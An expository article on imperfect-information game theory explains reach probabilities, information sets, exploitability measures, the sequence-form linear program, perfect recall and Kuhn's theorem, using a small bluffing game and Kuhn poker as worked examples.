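# Reach probabilities and the weighting of histories within information sets in imperfect-information games

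## Game trees, information sets and distance from equilibrium

In imperfect-information games, such as poker and many negotiations and auctions, players must act without having seen everything that has happened. A poker player who faces a bet does not know the opponent's cards and must choose one response for all the hands the opponent might hold. The weight each hand should get depends on how likely play was to reach this bet with that hand, which depends on the deal and on how everyone plays. Game theorists call the probability that play passes through a given point the reach probability of that point. They need it to calculate what a strategy earns and how much a player could gain by switching to another.

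### The tree and what the players can see

The standard model is the extensive-form game, which represents a game as a tree. Play starts at the root, and each action moves it along one branch. A history is the sequence of actions from the start of the game up to some point. At every history where the game continues, either one of the players or chance picks the next action. Chance is a fictitious player whose probabilities everyone knows in advance. A history that ends the game is terminal and fixes a payoff for each player. If the payoffs of two players always add up to zero, the game is zero-sum, and one number per terminal history is enough to give both payoffs.

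The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave the general definition in 1953. Three years earlier, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, he had solved a game small enough to draw on a sheet of paper. Two players each put in one unit and draw one card from a deck of three. They then take turns to pass or bet one more unit. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so the tree has thirty terminal histories.

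An information set is a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. In Kuhn's game, for example, a first player who holds the middle card cannot tell whether the opponent has the highest card or the lowest, so both histories belong to the same information set. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, counts twelve information sets in this game, six per player, and shows how they change with the rules. If the dealer lets the first player see the opponent's card, each of the first player's sets shrinks to a single history. If the second player may not look at their own card, that player's sets get bigger. The same actions must be available at every history in an information set, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell the histories apart. In chess, the limiting case, every information set contains exactly one history.

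A policy, often called a "behaviour strategy" or simply a "strategy", gives a player's action probabilities at each of that player's information sets. The same probabilities apply to every history in a set, so a player cannot fold to strong hands and call weak ones without being able to tell them apart. The older approach lists complete plans, each with one action for every information set, and randomises over them. After merging choices that obviously made no difference, Kuhn had 27 plans for the first player and 64 for the second. Discarding the poor plans still left twelve basic optimal mixtures for the first player. When Kuhn rewrote these as action probabilities, they reduced to a family with one free parameter.

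Once every player has a policy, each terminal history z has a definite probability, Pr(z), which is the product of the probabilities of all the actions on the way to it, chance moves included. Player i's expected payoff is then

u_i = Σ Pr(z) · u_i(z), summed over all terminal histories z.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that maximises one player's expected payoff while the other players keep their policies. A profile consists of one policy for each player, and it is a Nash equilibrium if every policy in it is a best response to the rest. John Nash defined the concept in 1950 and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) note in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that researchers routinely treat Nash equilibrium as the default solution of a game. Nash's proof lets players randomise over complete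 plans, but Sakos (2025) points out in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* that an equilibrium in policies may not exist unless the game has perfect recall, which roughly means that no player forgets anything.

A two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the most that Player 1 can guarantee whatever Player 2 does. By the minimax theorem, it is also the lowest payoff to which Player 2 can hold Player 1. Algorithms can find an equilibrium of such a game in time polynomial in its size. Finding one is much harder with three players, even in toy games. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, cites an exact solver that solved a three-player version of Kuhn poker in 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck but failed to finish in eight hours with five cards.

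So in practice people often settle for an approximation. A profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

### A game with one hidden hand

The following zero-sum game is about the smallest that poses the problem. The payoffs shown are Player 1's, and Player 2 receives the negative.

Player 1 first chooses whether to enter or to stay out, which ends the game with a payoff of 0. After entry, chance deals Player 2 a strong hand with probability 1/4 or a weak hand with probability 3/4, and only Player 2 sees it. Player 2 must bet a strong hand. With a weak hand, Player 2 bluffs by betting with probability b and otherwise checks, which ends the game, and Player 1 gains one unit. If Player 2 bets, Player 1 sees the bet but not the hand, and calls with probability c or folds. Player 1 loses one unit by folding. By calling, Player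 1 loses two units against a strong hand and wins two against a weak one.

The histories "enter, strong, bet" and "enter, weak, bet" together form one information set, and the single number c has to serve for both. Given that Player 1 has entered, the game can end in five ways:

| What happens after entry | Probability | Payoff to Player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hand, bet, fold | (1/4)(1 − c) | −1 |
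| Strong hand, bet, call | (1/4)c | −2 |
| Weak hand, check | (3/4)(1 − b) | +1 |
| Weak hand, bet, fold | (3/4)b(1 − c) | −1 |
| Weak hand, bet, call | (3/4)bc | +2 |

The two strong-hand rows add up to −1/4 − c/4. The three weak-hand rows add up to 3/4 − 3b/2 + 9bc/4. Player 1's expected payoff from entering is therefore

1/2 − c/4 − 3b/2 + 9bc/4.

The terms that Player 1 controls come to c(9b − 1)/4. If b is below 1/9, Player 1 does best never to call, but then Player 2 would want to bluff every time, so b would not be below 1/9. If b is above 1/9, Player 1 should always call, but then Player 2 would want to stop bluffing. So b must equal 1/9 in equilibrium. Player 2 will mix bluffs and checks only if both do equally well, and since the terms in b come to −(3b/4)(2 − 3c), that requires c = 2/3. Substituting both values into the formula gives a payoff of 1/3, which is the value of the game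 to Player 1. This is better than staying out, so in equilibrium Player 1 always enters, then calls with probability 2/3, and Player 2 bluffs with probability 1/9.

After entry, this game is the same as Basic Endgame in Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker*, with the two players' roles swapped. Their general formulas give the same 1/9 and 2/3 for an ante of 1, a bet of 1 and a strong hand one time in four. The calling rate depends only on the size of the bet relative to the ante, so if strong hands came one time in ten, Player 1 would still call two bets in three, but the bluffing rate would drop to 1/27. Each player's probability gives the other player the same expected payoff from either of two actions, which Ferguson and Ferguson call the Indifference Principle.

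The model comes from a situation in the last round of five-card stud, where one player may be showing four cards of a possible straight and the strength of the hand depends on whether the hidden fifth card completes it. Ferguson and Ferguson warn that the probability of a strong hand is "an extraordinarily complex entity" in real play, because the players have to work it out from three earlier rounds of cards and betting. In the small game, a chance move sets this probability at 1/4.

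### Measuring the distance

The basic measure of a profile's distance from equilibrium is the deviation gain, a term from *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026). It is the most that one player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs, which equals the payoff of a best response minus the player's present payoff.

Suppose in the small game Player 1 enters and always calls, while Player 2 bluffs with every weak hand, so that b = c = 1. Player 1's payoff is 1, and it cannot do better against constant bluffing, so its deviation gain is 0. Player 2 could cut Player 1's payoff to 1/4 by never bluffing, so Player 2's deviation gain is 3/4.

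In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a single policy is the value of the game to the player minus the expected payoff the policy guarantees against its worst opponent. Always calling guarantees Player 1 an expected payoff of 1/4, which it gets against an opponent who never bluffs, so its exploitability is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Bluffing with every weak hand guarantees Player 2 only −1, and the game's value to Player 2 is −1/3, so that policy has an exploitability of 2/3. Player 1 can't gain by changing its policy against this opponent, but the policy is still exploitable because exploitability is measured against the worst possible opponent, while the deviation gain is measured against the current one.

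The totals agree, since 0 + 3/4 = 1/12 + 2/3. This holds for every profile of a two-player zero-sum game, because the players' present payoffs cancel in the first sum and their game values cancel in the second, so both sums reduce to what the two best responses earn. As *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains, one can therefore compute the total without knowing the value of the game, which is useful because finding that value is in general as hard as solving the game. Computing exact best responses still requires traversing the whole tree, which is infeasible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with its roughly 10^160 decision points.

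In a symmetric game, the value is zero and a strategy's exploitability is its expected loss to the opponent that best exploits it. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues use this measure in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* for two-player limit hold'em, which becomes symmetric when the players swap seats for a second hand. They measure exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750, and the best policy they computed was exploitable by 2.2. The 2.2 figure applies only to a simplified game that groups similar hands together. They write that the calculation is generally intractable in the full game.

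Terminology for whole profiles is inconsistent. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, calls the sum of the deviation gains NashConv and reserves "exploitability" for that sum divided by the number of players. Fan and Farina also take the average. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, call the sum regret, a word that Zinkevich and colleagues reserve for repeated play. Ganzfried uses "exploitability" for the largest deviation gain of any player, which Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, call the best-response gap. For the profile with b = c = 1, the sum is 3/4, the average is 3/8 and the maximum is 3/4. Ganzfried presents the maximum as an extension of an older two-player definition, the larger of the two policies' exploitabilities,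 but the older definition gives 2/3 for this profile.

All of these are zero at an equilibrium and only there, so the choice among them matters only for approximate solutions. An average of ε guarantees only that no player can gain more than nε, where n is the number of players. With two players this makes the profile a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, as *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (2026) notes. With six players, an average of 0.01 allows one player to gain up to 0.06.

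The measures can also differ on whether a change made things worse. In an example from Li and Huang, player j can end a zero-sum game at once and win 1 from player i, or hand the move to i, who then chooses between a draw and winning 1 from j. At first j hands over the move and i takes the draw, so each could gain 1 by changing. If i switches to the winning action, i has nothing further to gain, but j's deviation gain rises to 2. The maximum therefore rises from 1 to 2, while the sum stays at 2. Li and Huang prefer the maximum because a small maximum protects every player. However, neither policy has become more exploitable in the worst-case sense. Player i secures −1 before and after the switch, since j can always end the game, and j's policy is exploitable by 2 throughout.

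The sum is smoother than the largest deviation gain, so it is easier to minimise step by step. In Ganzfried's tests on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, minimising the sum reduced the largest deviation gain to 0.0016, compared with 0.0236 from minimising that gain directly.

### Two histories behind one bet

These measures all compare policies over the whole game, but Player 1 has to decide at a single information set, facing a bet that could have come from either of two histories. Calling earns three units more than folding against a weak hand and one unit less against a strong hand. Chance deals three weak hands for every strong one, so a player who weighted the histories in that proportion would always call. An opponent who noticed would stop bluffing, and Player 1's payoff would drop from 1/3 to 1/4. The weights should also reflect how often Player 2 bets each kind of hand. Player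 2 bets every strong hand but, in equilibrium, only one weak hand in nine.

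## Reach probabilities and how they enter payoffs

The reach probability of a history h, written r(h), is the product of the probabilities of the actions leading to h. In the small game, play reaches "enter, weak, bet" only if Player 1 enters, chance deals a weak hand and Player 2 bluffs, so the reach probability of that history is the entry probability times 3/4 times b.

### Own reach and others' reach

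The order of multiplication does not matter, so one can group the factors by player. For a given player i, own reach r_i(h) is the product of i's own action probabilities on the way to h, and others' reach r_-i(h) is the product of everything else:

r(h) = r_i(h) · r_-i(h).

A player's own reach is 1 if that player has not yet acted on the way to h. Here the others' reach includes the chance probabilities, as it does in Sakos (2025), *Lecture 14—Learning in Extensive Form Games*. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) keeps them as a separate factor. The full product is the same under both conventions, but anyone comparing formulas has to check which convention each one uses.

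Suppose Player 1 enters with probability 0.1 and Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in three, so b = 1/3. From Player 1's side, the two histories behind a bet look like this:

| History | Own reach | Others' reach | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, strong, bet | 0.1 | 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Enter, weak, bet | 0.1 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25 | 0.025 |

Player 1 thus faces a bet in one game out of twenty. Own reach is the same in both rows because Player 1 entered on the way to each history. With perfect recall, a player's own reach is the same for every history in an information set, so any difference in reach between two of those histories comes from others' reach. If Player 1 always entered, both reach probabilities would rise tenfold to 0.25, while others' reach would not change.

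The split between own reach and others' reach depends on the player. For Player 2, the history "enter, weak, bet" has an own reach of 1/3 and an others' reach of 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075. The product is again 0.025.

### Payoff as a sum over endings

In the payoff formula, Pr(z) is simply r(z). Splitting it gives

u_i = Σ r_i(z) · r_-i(z) · u_i(z), summed over all terminal histories z.

Player i controls only the first factor in each term.

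Player 1 enters with probability e. The expected payoff from entering is 1/2 − c/4 − 3b/2 + 9bc/4, which equals c/2 when b = 1/3. Staying out pays 0, so Player 1's expected payoff in the whole game is ec/2. At e = 0.1, a Player 1 who always calls (c = 1) earns 0.05 per game on average.

This payoff is a straight-line function of c when e is fixed, and of e when c is fixed. In any game with perfect recall, the payoff is likewise linear in the action probabilities at any single information set when those at all other sets are fixed. As Ganzfried (2026) explains in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, no path visits the same information set twice, so each product contains at most one action probability from that set.

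But the payoff is not linear in the policy as a whole, because e and c are multiplied together. The policy that never enters and would never call (e = c = 0) earns 0, and the policy that always enters and always calls (e = c = 1) earns 1/2. The policy halfway between them (e = c = 1/2) earns 1/8, whereas a linear payoff would give 1/4. Kroer (2022) explains in *Lecture Note 6* that this happens whenever a player has more than one action on the path to an ending.

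It makes a good policy harder to find. At e = c = 0, Player 1 gains nothing by raising e alone, since entering and then folding to every bet also earns 0. Raising c alone gains nothing either, since Player 1 never gets to call. Raising both to 1 gains 1/2, but a method that adjusts one probability at a time and keeps only changes that improve the payoff would never leave the starting point.

### Replacing probabilities with weights

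A change of variables solves this problem. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and in the 1990s Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it into the sequence form, now the standard method. The derivation here follows von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*.

A sequence is the list of one player's own actions on the way to some point in the tree. Player 1 has five in the small game: the empty sequence, "out", "enter", "enter, call" and "enter, fold". Each gets one variable, its realization weight. This weight is the player's own reach, the product of the player's own action probabilities along the sequence. For example, x(enter) = e, and the single variable x(enter, call) replaces the troublesome product ec.

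The weights cannot be arbitrary numbers. Player 1's must satisfy

- x(empty) = 1
- x(out) + x(enter) = x(empty)
- x(enter, call) + x(enter, fold) = x(enter)

and none may be negative. These are flow constraints: the weight that arrives at an information set has to leave it again, divided among the actions. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) describes this as conservation of probability mass. If Player 1 enters with probability 0.1 and calls with probability 2/3, for example, "out" has weight 0.9 and "enter" 0.1, and the 0.1 splits into 1/15 for calling and 1/30 for folding. Conversely, any weights that meet the constraints come from some policy. Perfect recall matters here, because without it the histories in an information set could have different own sequences, and there would be no single weight to divide.

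Player 2's weights satisfy y(bluff) + y(check) = 1 with a weak hand, and the forced bet with a strong hand has weight 1. The weights sum to 1 separately for each hand because the hand is dealt by chance, and Player 2's weights do not include chance probabilities.

The chance probabilities are included in the payoffs instead. The entry for each pair of sequences, one from each player, is the sum of the payoffs at the terminal histories the pair leads to, each multiplied by the chance probabilities along its path. The following table shows these entries for the small game, with blanks where a pair leads to no terminal history. "Out" has a payoff of 0, so its row is omitted.

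| Player 1's sequence | Strong hand, forced bet | Weak hand, bluff | Weak hand, check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | | | 3/4 |
| Enter, fold | −1/4 | −3/4 | |
| Enter, call | −1/2 | 3/2 | |

Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of all entries, each multiplied by the weights of its row and column. Every term contains one weight from each player, so the payoff is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either player's weights when the other's are fixed.

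At b = 1/3, for instance, "enter" earns 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 per unit of weight. "Enter, fold" earns −1/4 − 1/4 = −1/2, and "enter, call" earns −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Player 1's payoff is therefore

x(enter)/2 − x(enter, fold)/2,

which by the last flow constraint equals x(enter, call)/2. This is the old ec/2 with the product gone. Halfway in weights between staying out and entering to call, x(enter) and x(enter, call) are both 1/2, and Player 1 earns 1/4, exactly midway. In action probabilities that point is e = 1/2 and c = 1, which is how Player 1 would behave after tossing a coin between the two plans. The trap at e = c = 0 has gone as well, since moving any weight from "out" to "enter, call" raises the payoff at once.

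Others' reach enters this calculation through the coefficients. For example, the coefficient of 1/2 on "enter" is the others' reach of the ending "enter, weak, check" times its payoff of 1. The coefficients change if Player 2 bluffs more or the dealer uses a different deck, but Player 1's constraints stay the same because they contain no one else's probabilities.

### Solving for equilibrium

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves very large ones. Finding a best response to a fixed opponent is now a linear program. Finding an equilibrium looks harder, because both players' weights vary and the payoff contains their products.

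In a two-player zero-sum game there is a way around this. Player 2 wants the bluffing rate b that makes Player 1's best-response payoff as small as possible. Call that payoff v, and let w be the most that Player 1 can collect at the information set facing a bet, with each history weighted by others' reach. Folding and calling are both possible there, so w must be at least what each of them yields:

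- w ≥ −1/4 − 3b/4 (fold)
- w ≥ −1/2 + 3b/2 (call)

Entering yields w plus the gain from hands that Player 2 checks, and staying out yields nothing:

- v ≥ w + (3/4)(1 − b) (enter)
- v ≥ 0 (stay out)

Player 2 then minimises v over v, w and b, with b between 0 and 1. The problem no longer contains products of variables. For each b, the smallest feasible v is Player 1's best-response payoff. This payoff falls as v = 1/2 − 3b/2 until b = 1/9, where Player 1 switches from folding to calling, and then rises as v = 1/4 + 3b/4. The minimum is therefore at b = 1/9, which gives the equilibrium bluffing rate and the value of 1/3 found earlier. Von Stengel derives the general version using linear programming duality, which turns Player 1's maximisation into a minimisation with the same optimal value, so that Player 2's weights can be included as variables.

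Folding loses a full unit and calling does no better, but w is only −1/3 at the solution because others' reach for the bet is 1/4 + (3/4)(1/9) = 1/3, and 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3. Ferrando and Kohn (2026), in *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel*, prove that in best-response programs for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, variables like w always equal the reach contributed by the opponent and chance, times the payoff the player can expect once at the information set.

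The other advantage of using sequences is that the problem is smaller. A player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty sequence, whereas the number of complete plans is the product of the numbers of actions at all the information sets. Von Stengel mentions a simplified poker game with 13 information sets and 8,192 plans. With two actions at each set, the player has only 27 sequences. Ferrando and Kohn model one batter's turn against a pitcher, lasting up to six pitches. The batter chooses between two actions at each information set, and their upper bound on the number of sets is of the order of 32^6, or about a billion. The number of complete plans could then have hundreds of millions of digits, while the linear program grows only in proportion to the game tree.

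Outside two-player zero-sum games, the sequence form still describes the game compactly, but the linear program no longer applies. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that when a two-player game is not zero-sum, the equilibrium conditions again contain products of variables. With three players, each payoff term is a product of three weights, so fixing one player's policy still leaves a product of the other two players' weights.

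### Getting action probabilities back

To play the game, Player 1 must recover action probabilities from the weights by taking ratios: c = x(enter, call) / x(enter). If Player 1 never enters, both weights are 0 and the ratio is undefined. The weights therefore give action probabilities only at the information sets that the player's own choices leave open. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) call this set of probabilities a "behavior plan" in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*.

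Player 1's policies form a square in action probabilities, with e along one side and c along the other, but a triangle in weights. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) note in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* that the weights of a player's final sequences determine all the player's other weights. Here the final sequences are "out", "enter, call" and "enter, fold", and their weights add up to 1. The whole edge of the square where e = 0 collapses into the triangle's "out" corner, so the value of c is lost there. Near that corner, two policies can be very close in weights but far apart in action probabilities. If x(enter) is 0.001, shifting a weight of 0.0005 from folding to calling raises c by 0.5.

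The missing ratio does not affect payoffs, since a Player 1 who never enters earns 0 whatever c is. It matters if Player 1 might enter by mistake and should then still play sensibly. The usual remedy is to force every action to have a small positive probability, solve that game, and let the minimum shrink to zero. Ganzfried uses a one-player decision to show why the order of taking ratios and limits matters. The player can stop and receive 1, or go on and choose between a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. If each action must have probability at least ε/(1 + ε), the best policy goes on with that probability and then picks the good action with probability 1/(1 + ε). As ε shrinks, the probability of going on and the probability of going on and choosing the good action both tend to 0. Dividing their limits gives 0/0, but the ratio of the second to the first tends to 1. Ganzfried's algorithm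 therefore computes the ratios before taking the limit, as Miltersen and Sørensen's does.

The player's choice also depends on whether the minimum applies to action probabilities or to the weights of action sequences. Miltersen and Sørensen analyse a decision with the same structure and require a weight of at least ε^k for a sequence of k actions. The player can then go on more often while keeping the weight of the bad ending at ε². If the minimum instead applies to each action probability, going on more often also makes the bad ending more likely, so the player stops.

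A different problem arises where the others' reach is zero. The player's own weights may be positive there and the ratio well defined, but every payoff coefficient is zero, so the choice has no effect on the expected payoff against that opponent. Miltersen and Sørensen quote an example from Koller and Pfeffer, who implemented the method in software. A player is sure of winning $1 against an optimal opponent, but the opponent blunders and offers an immediate $10,000. A policy that ignores the offer and plays on for the $1 still counts as optimal.

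## Perfect recall and what it guarantees

Under perfect recall, a player's own reach is the same at every history in an information set. The sequence form relies on this to give each set a single incoming weight. Perfect recall also ensures that no path visits an information set twice, which is why the payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one set. Harold Kuhn introduced the condition in 1953, and most work on extensive-form games now assumes it.

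### The definition

For a player i and a history h, let X_i(h) be i's own sequence at h, with the information sets now written in. It lists, in order, the information sets at which i has already acted on the way to h and the action i took at each. Player i has perfect recall if any two histories h and h′ that share one of i's information sets also share an own sequence:

X_i(h) = X_i(h′).

A game has perfect recall if every player does. Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall* that a player with perfect recall could not tell apart two histories in the same information set, even by reviewing their entire experience of the game.

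In the small game, Player 1's own sequence is the same, "at the first decision, enter", at both histories in which Player 2 has bet. Player 2 has not acted before deciding whether to bluff, so Player 2's own sequence there is empty.

Farina and Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 13*, define perfect recall by the player's actions alone. Their definition is equivalent to one that also includes the player's information sets, provided that actions at different information sets count as different actions. Without that convention, their definition would miss some cases of forgetting. Suppose a player sees a coin land, presses "continue" whichever way it fell, and later cannot remember how it landed. The list of actions is "continue" in both cases, but the player pressed it at different information sets.

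Perfect recall is a weaker condition than perfect information, which means that every information set contains exactly one history, as in chess, so the player to act knows everything that has happened. Perfect recall requires only that players remember their own actions and what they knew when taking them. Perfect information implies perfect recall, because a set with one history has only one own sequence. The reverse is false: in the small game, Player 1 has perfect recall but must answer a bet without knowing the bettor's hand.

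Kuhn's own definition requires that if a player's complete plan leaves one history in an information set reachable, it leaves them all reachable. In the small game, every plan that starts by entering leaves both histories behind the bet reachable, and every plan that starts by staying out makes both unreachable. Reinhard Selten's 1975 version requires that if one history in an information set comes after a particular choice by the player, they all do. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that these two definitions and two later ones are equivalent, even in games that may never end or that offer infinitely many actions.

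### Knowledge, actions and order

Ritzberger's *Recall in extensive form games* breaks perfect recall into three independent conditions: players remember what they knew, they remember what they did, and their information sets have an unambiguous order in time. In the precise versions of these conditions, a player's information set I comes before J if some path through the tree goes through I and later through J.

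- Knowledge: if I comes before J, every path through J also goes through I.
- Actions: if two histories in J have both passed through I, the player took the same action at I in both.
- Order: no information set comes before itself, and if I comes before J and J before K, then I comes before K.

Together these conditions imply perfect recall. Suppose one of two histories in J has passed through I. By the knowledge condition, any path through the other history also goes through I, and by the order condition it does so before J. The two histories have therefore passed through the same information sets. By the order condition they did so in the same sequence, and by the actions condition the player chose the same actions.

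Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Someone who can't remember whether they locked the door, and has to decide whether to go back, has forgotten an action. The player who forgets how the coin landed has lost knowledge. The order condition fails for an absent-minded player, who can face the same decision twice without knowing whether it is the first time. In a less familiar example from Schlegel and Sun, people who send transactions to a blockchain's waiting pool do not know in what order others will process them.

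The division bears on whether a rational player must have perfect recall. In the working paper *Perfect Recall*, Ritzberger argues that rationality does not guarantee a clear order of past and future, and so does not guarantee perfect recall. If the order is clear, though, perfect recall arguably does follow from rationality, because a rational player would use the memory of past choices to rule out histories until no more could be ruled out that way.

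### Three consequences

With perfect recall, a player's own reach is the same at every history in an information set. Own reach r_i(h) is the product of the probabilities that i's policy gives to the actions in X_i(h), and all histories in the set share the same own sequence, so we can write r_i(I) for the whole set. If Player 1 could instead enter the small game by two different doors, used them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, and could not remember which one had led to the bet, the histories in the information set after the bet would have two different own reaches. Kuhn's definition is the same property restricted to complete plans, under which own reach is always 0 or 1.

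It also follows that no path goes through the same information set twice. If one did, first at history h and later at h′, player i's own sequence X_i(h′) would contain everything in X_i(h) plus at least the action taken at h. The two sequences would have different lengths, so h and h′ could not belong to the same information set.

The last consequence of perfect recall is that a player's information sets form a forest, which is a collection of one or more separate trees. If the player has already acted before reaching an information set I, the last entry in I's own sequence consists of an earlier information set J, called the parent of I, and the action taken there. Every history in I passes through some history in J, and all the histories in J share one own sequence, so J's own sequence must be I's without the last entry. Each step from a set to its parent therefore shortens the sequence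 by one entry, so a chain of parents can't loop and must end at a set where the player has not acted before.

In Kuhn's three-card poker, Player 1's forest has three trees, one for each card. Each tree has the opening decision at its root and, below it, the decision Player 1 faces after passing and seeing the opponent bet. Player 2 acts only once in any game, so each of Player 2's six information sets is a separate tree with a single node. Farina joins a player's trees into one by adding a root where the player observes the card.

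No path goes through two information sets that follow different actions at J, because a path passes through J only once and so can't take both actions. If a path goes through I and later through J, then I is in J's own sequence, so every path through J goes through I. Any two of a player's information sets are therefore either disjoint, with no path in common, or nested, with every path through one also going through the other. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call this property "Trivial Intersection". They also prove the converse, that a player has perfect recall if the player's choices, treated as sets of paths, are always either disjoint or nested.

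### Kuhn's theorem

A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game starts, whereas a policy makes a separate random choice at each information set. A mixed strategy can therefore correlate choices at different points in the game, but Kuhn's theorem shows that with perfect recall this gives the player no advantage. For every mixed strategy, there is a policy that gives each terminal history the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the other players do. Every policy likewise has an equivalent mixed strategy.

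In von Stengel's simplified poker game, switching from a mixed strategy to a policy cuts the number of free probabilities from 8,191 to 13.

The proof from mixed strategy to policy works by conditioning on the player's own earlier actions. For any own sequence X, let σ(X) be the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to plans that choose every action in X. At an information set I with own sequence X_I, give action a the probability

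b(a) = σ(X_I followed by a) / σ(X_I).

This is the probability that the chosen plan takes a at I, given that it takes all the player's own actions that lead to I. Every plan takes exactly one action at I, so these probabilities add up to 1. If σ(X_I) is zero, the player never gets to I, so the probabilities there can be chosen arbitrarily.

Now follow the path to a terminal history z on which the player takes actions a₁, a₂, …, a_m. The player's own reach of z under the new policy is

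σ(a₁) × σ(a₁, a₂)/σ(a₁) × … × σ(a₁, …, a_m)/σ(a₁, …, a_{m−1}).

Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving σ(a₁, …, a_m), the probability that the mixed strategy picked a plan that allows z. If a denominator is zero, an earlier factor is zero, and so is σ(a₁, …, a_m). The others' reach of z has not changed either, so z has the same reach probability as before.

Suppose Player 1 in the small game mixes over three plans:

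| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stay out, but call if ever facing a bet | 0.5 |
| Enter and call | 0.2 |
| Enter and fold | 0.3 |

Player 1 enters with probability 0.5. Given entry, the chosen plan calls with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the matching policy has e = 0.5 and c = 0.4. Adding up the probabilities of all the plans that call would wrongly give c = 0.7. Player 1 would then enter and be ready to call 35% of the time, compared with 20% under the mixed strategy. When Player 2 bluffs with one weak hand in three, Player 1's payoff is ec/2, so the mistake would raise it from 0.1 to 0.175.

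The proof needs perfect recall to assign a single own sequence X_I to the whole information set. If histories in I had different own sequences, the formula could give a different probability for each, but a policy must use the same probability at every history in I. For example, a player who must choose the same side twice but cannot remember the first choice can toss a coin beforehand to decide between "left both times" and "right both times". The conditional probability of going left the second time is then 1 after left and 0 after right, so no single probability is correct for both histories.

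Going from a policy to a mixed strategy is easier. The player makes all the random choices in advance, one for each information set, and these choices together form a plan. The probability of drawing a plan that allows z is the product of the player's action probabilities on the way to z, because the probabilities at every other information set add up to 1. The proof requires only that no path meets an information set twice, because a plan fixes one action for each set, whereas a player following a policy would randomise again on a second visit. The conversion therefore also works for some players with imperfect recall. But Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, point out that absentmindedness can break the equivalence in both directions.

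Kuhn's theorem also explains why a game with perfect recall always has an equilibrium in policies. Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Each player's mixed strategy can be replaced with the matching policy without changing the payoffs, including those from every possible deviation, because the match holds whatever the other players do, so no player gains a reason to deviate.

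This proof covers finite games. With a continuum of actions, it is not obvious how to define a random plan. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give an example in which one player can propose any division of a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects it. A plan for the second player specifies which offers to accept. Some sets of offers are so irregular that if the first player picks an offer uniformly at random, the probability of acceptance is undefined. Robert Aumann avoided the problem in 1964 by letting the players' choices depend on an outside random draw. He showed that perfect recall is sufficient for a version of Kuhn's theorem in games with an infinite horizon. Ten years later, Schwarz proved under mild technical assumptions that perfect recall is also necessary.

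### Is perfect recall realistic?

Halpern and Pass call perfect recall an unreasonable assumption in practice. Most people in the middle of a bridge game do not remember the complete bidding and every card played, although both can matter a great deal. They add that software agents would generally need far too much memory to have perfect recall.

In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli and Generoso (2022) argue that information sets, as theorists usually draw them, mix up the information the rules give a player with what the player remembers. Kuhn's explanation of perfect recall has the same problem. He wrote that each player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember" earlier knowledge and choices, but Battigalli and Generoso find it unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering. They therefore describe the rules as a stream of messages to each player and treat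 memory separately, as a trait of the person playing.

In their framework, information sets can have perfect recall either because the players have perfect memories or because the rules give them a running record of everything they have seen and done. Two friends who play chess without writing down their moves have to remember them, while players in a tournament or online can look up the whole game. Similarly, the auctioneer in a repeated auction may announce only the latest winning bid or read out the full list of winning bids after every round.

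We can thus treat perfect recall as a description of the information a player has been given. A bridge player has heard every bid, so we can ask how much that player could gain by using all of them. A player who has forgotten the bidding acts the same way after different bids. A player with a perfect memory could also follow that policy, so its deviation gain and exploitability are still well defined. This is a good defence of perfect recall as a standard for judging play, but it doesn't help predict what forgetful people will do.

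Simplified models of large games are harder to defend in this way. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some methods shrink a game by making the players forget. If a poker model merges situations that differ only in cards the player saw earlier, the player in the model lacks that information. Own reach can then vary within an information set, and Kuhn's theorem no longer applies. But the full game still has perfect recall. A policy from the simplified game can be played in the full game by using the same probabilities in all the merged situations, so its exploitability there has the usual meaning. The simplification still undermines any guarantee about the method that produced the policy, if that guarantee assumed perfect recall.

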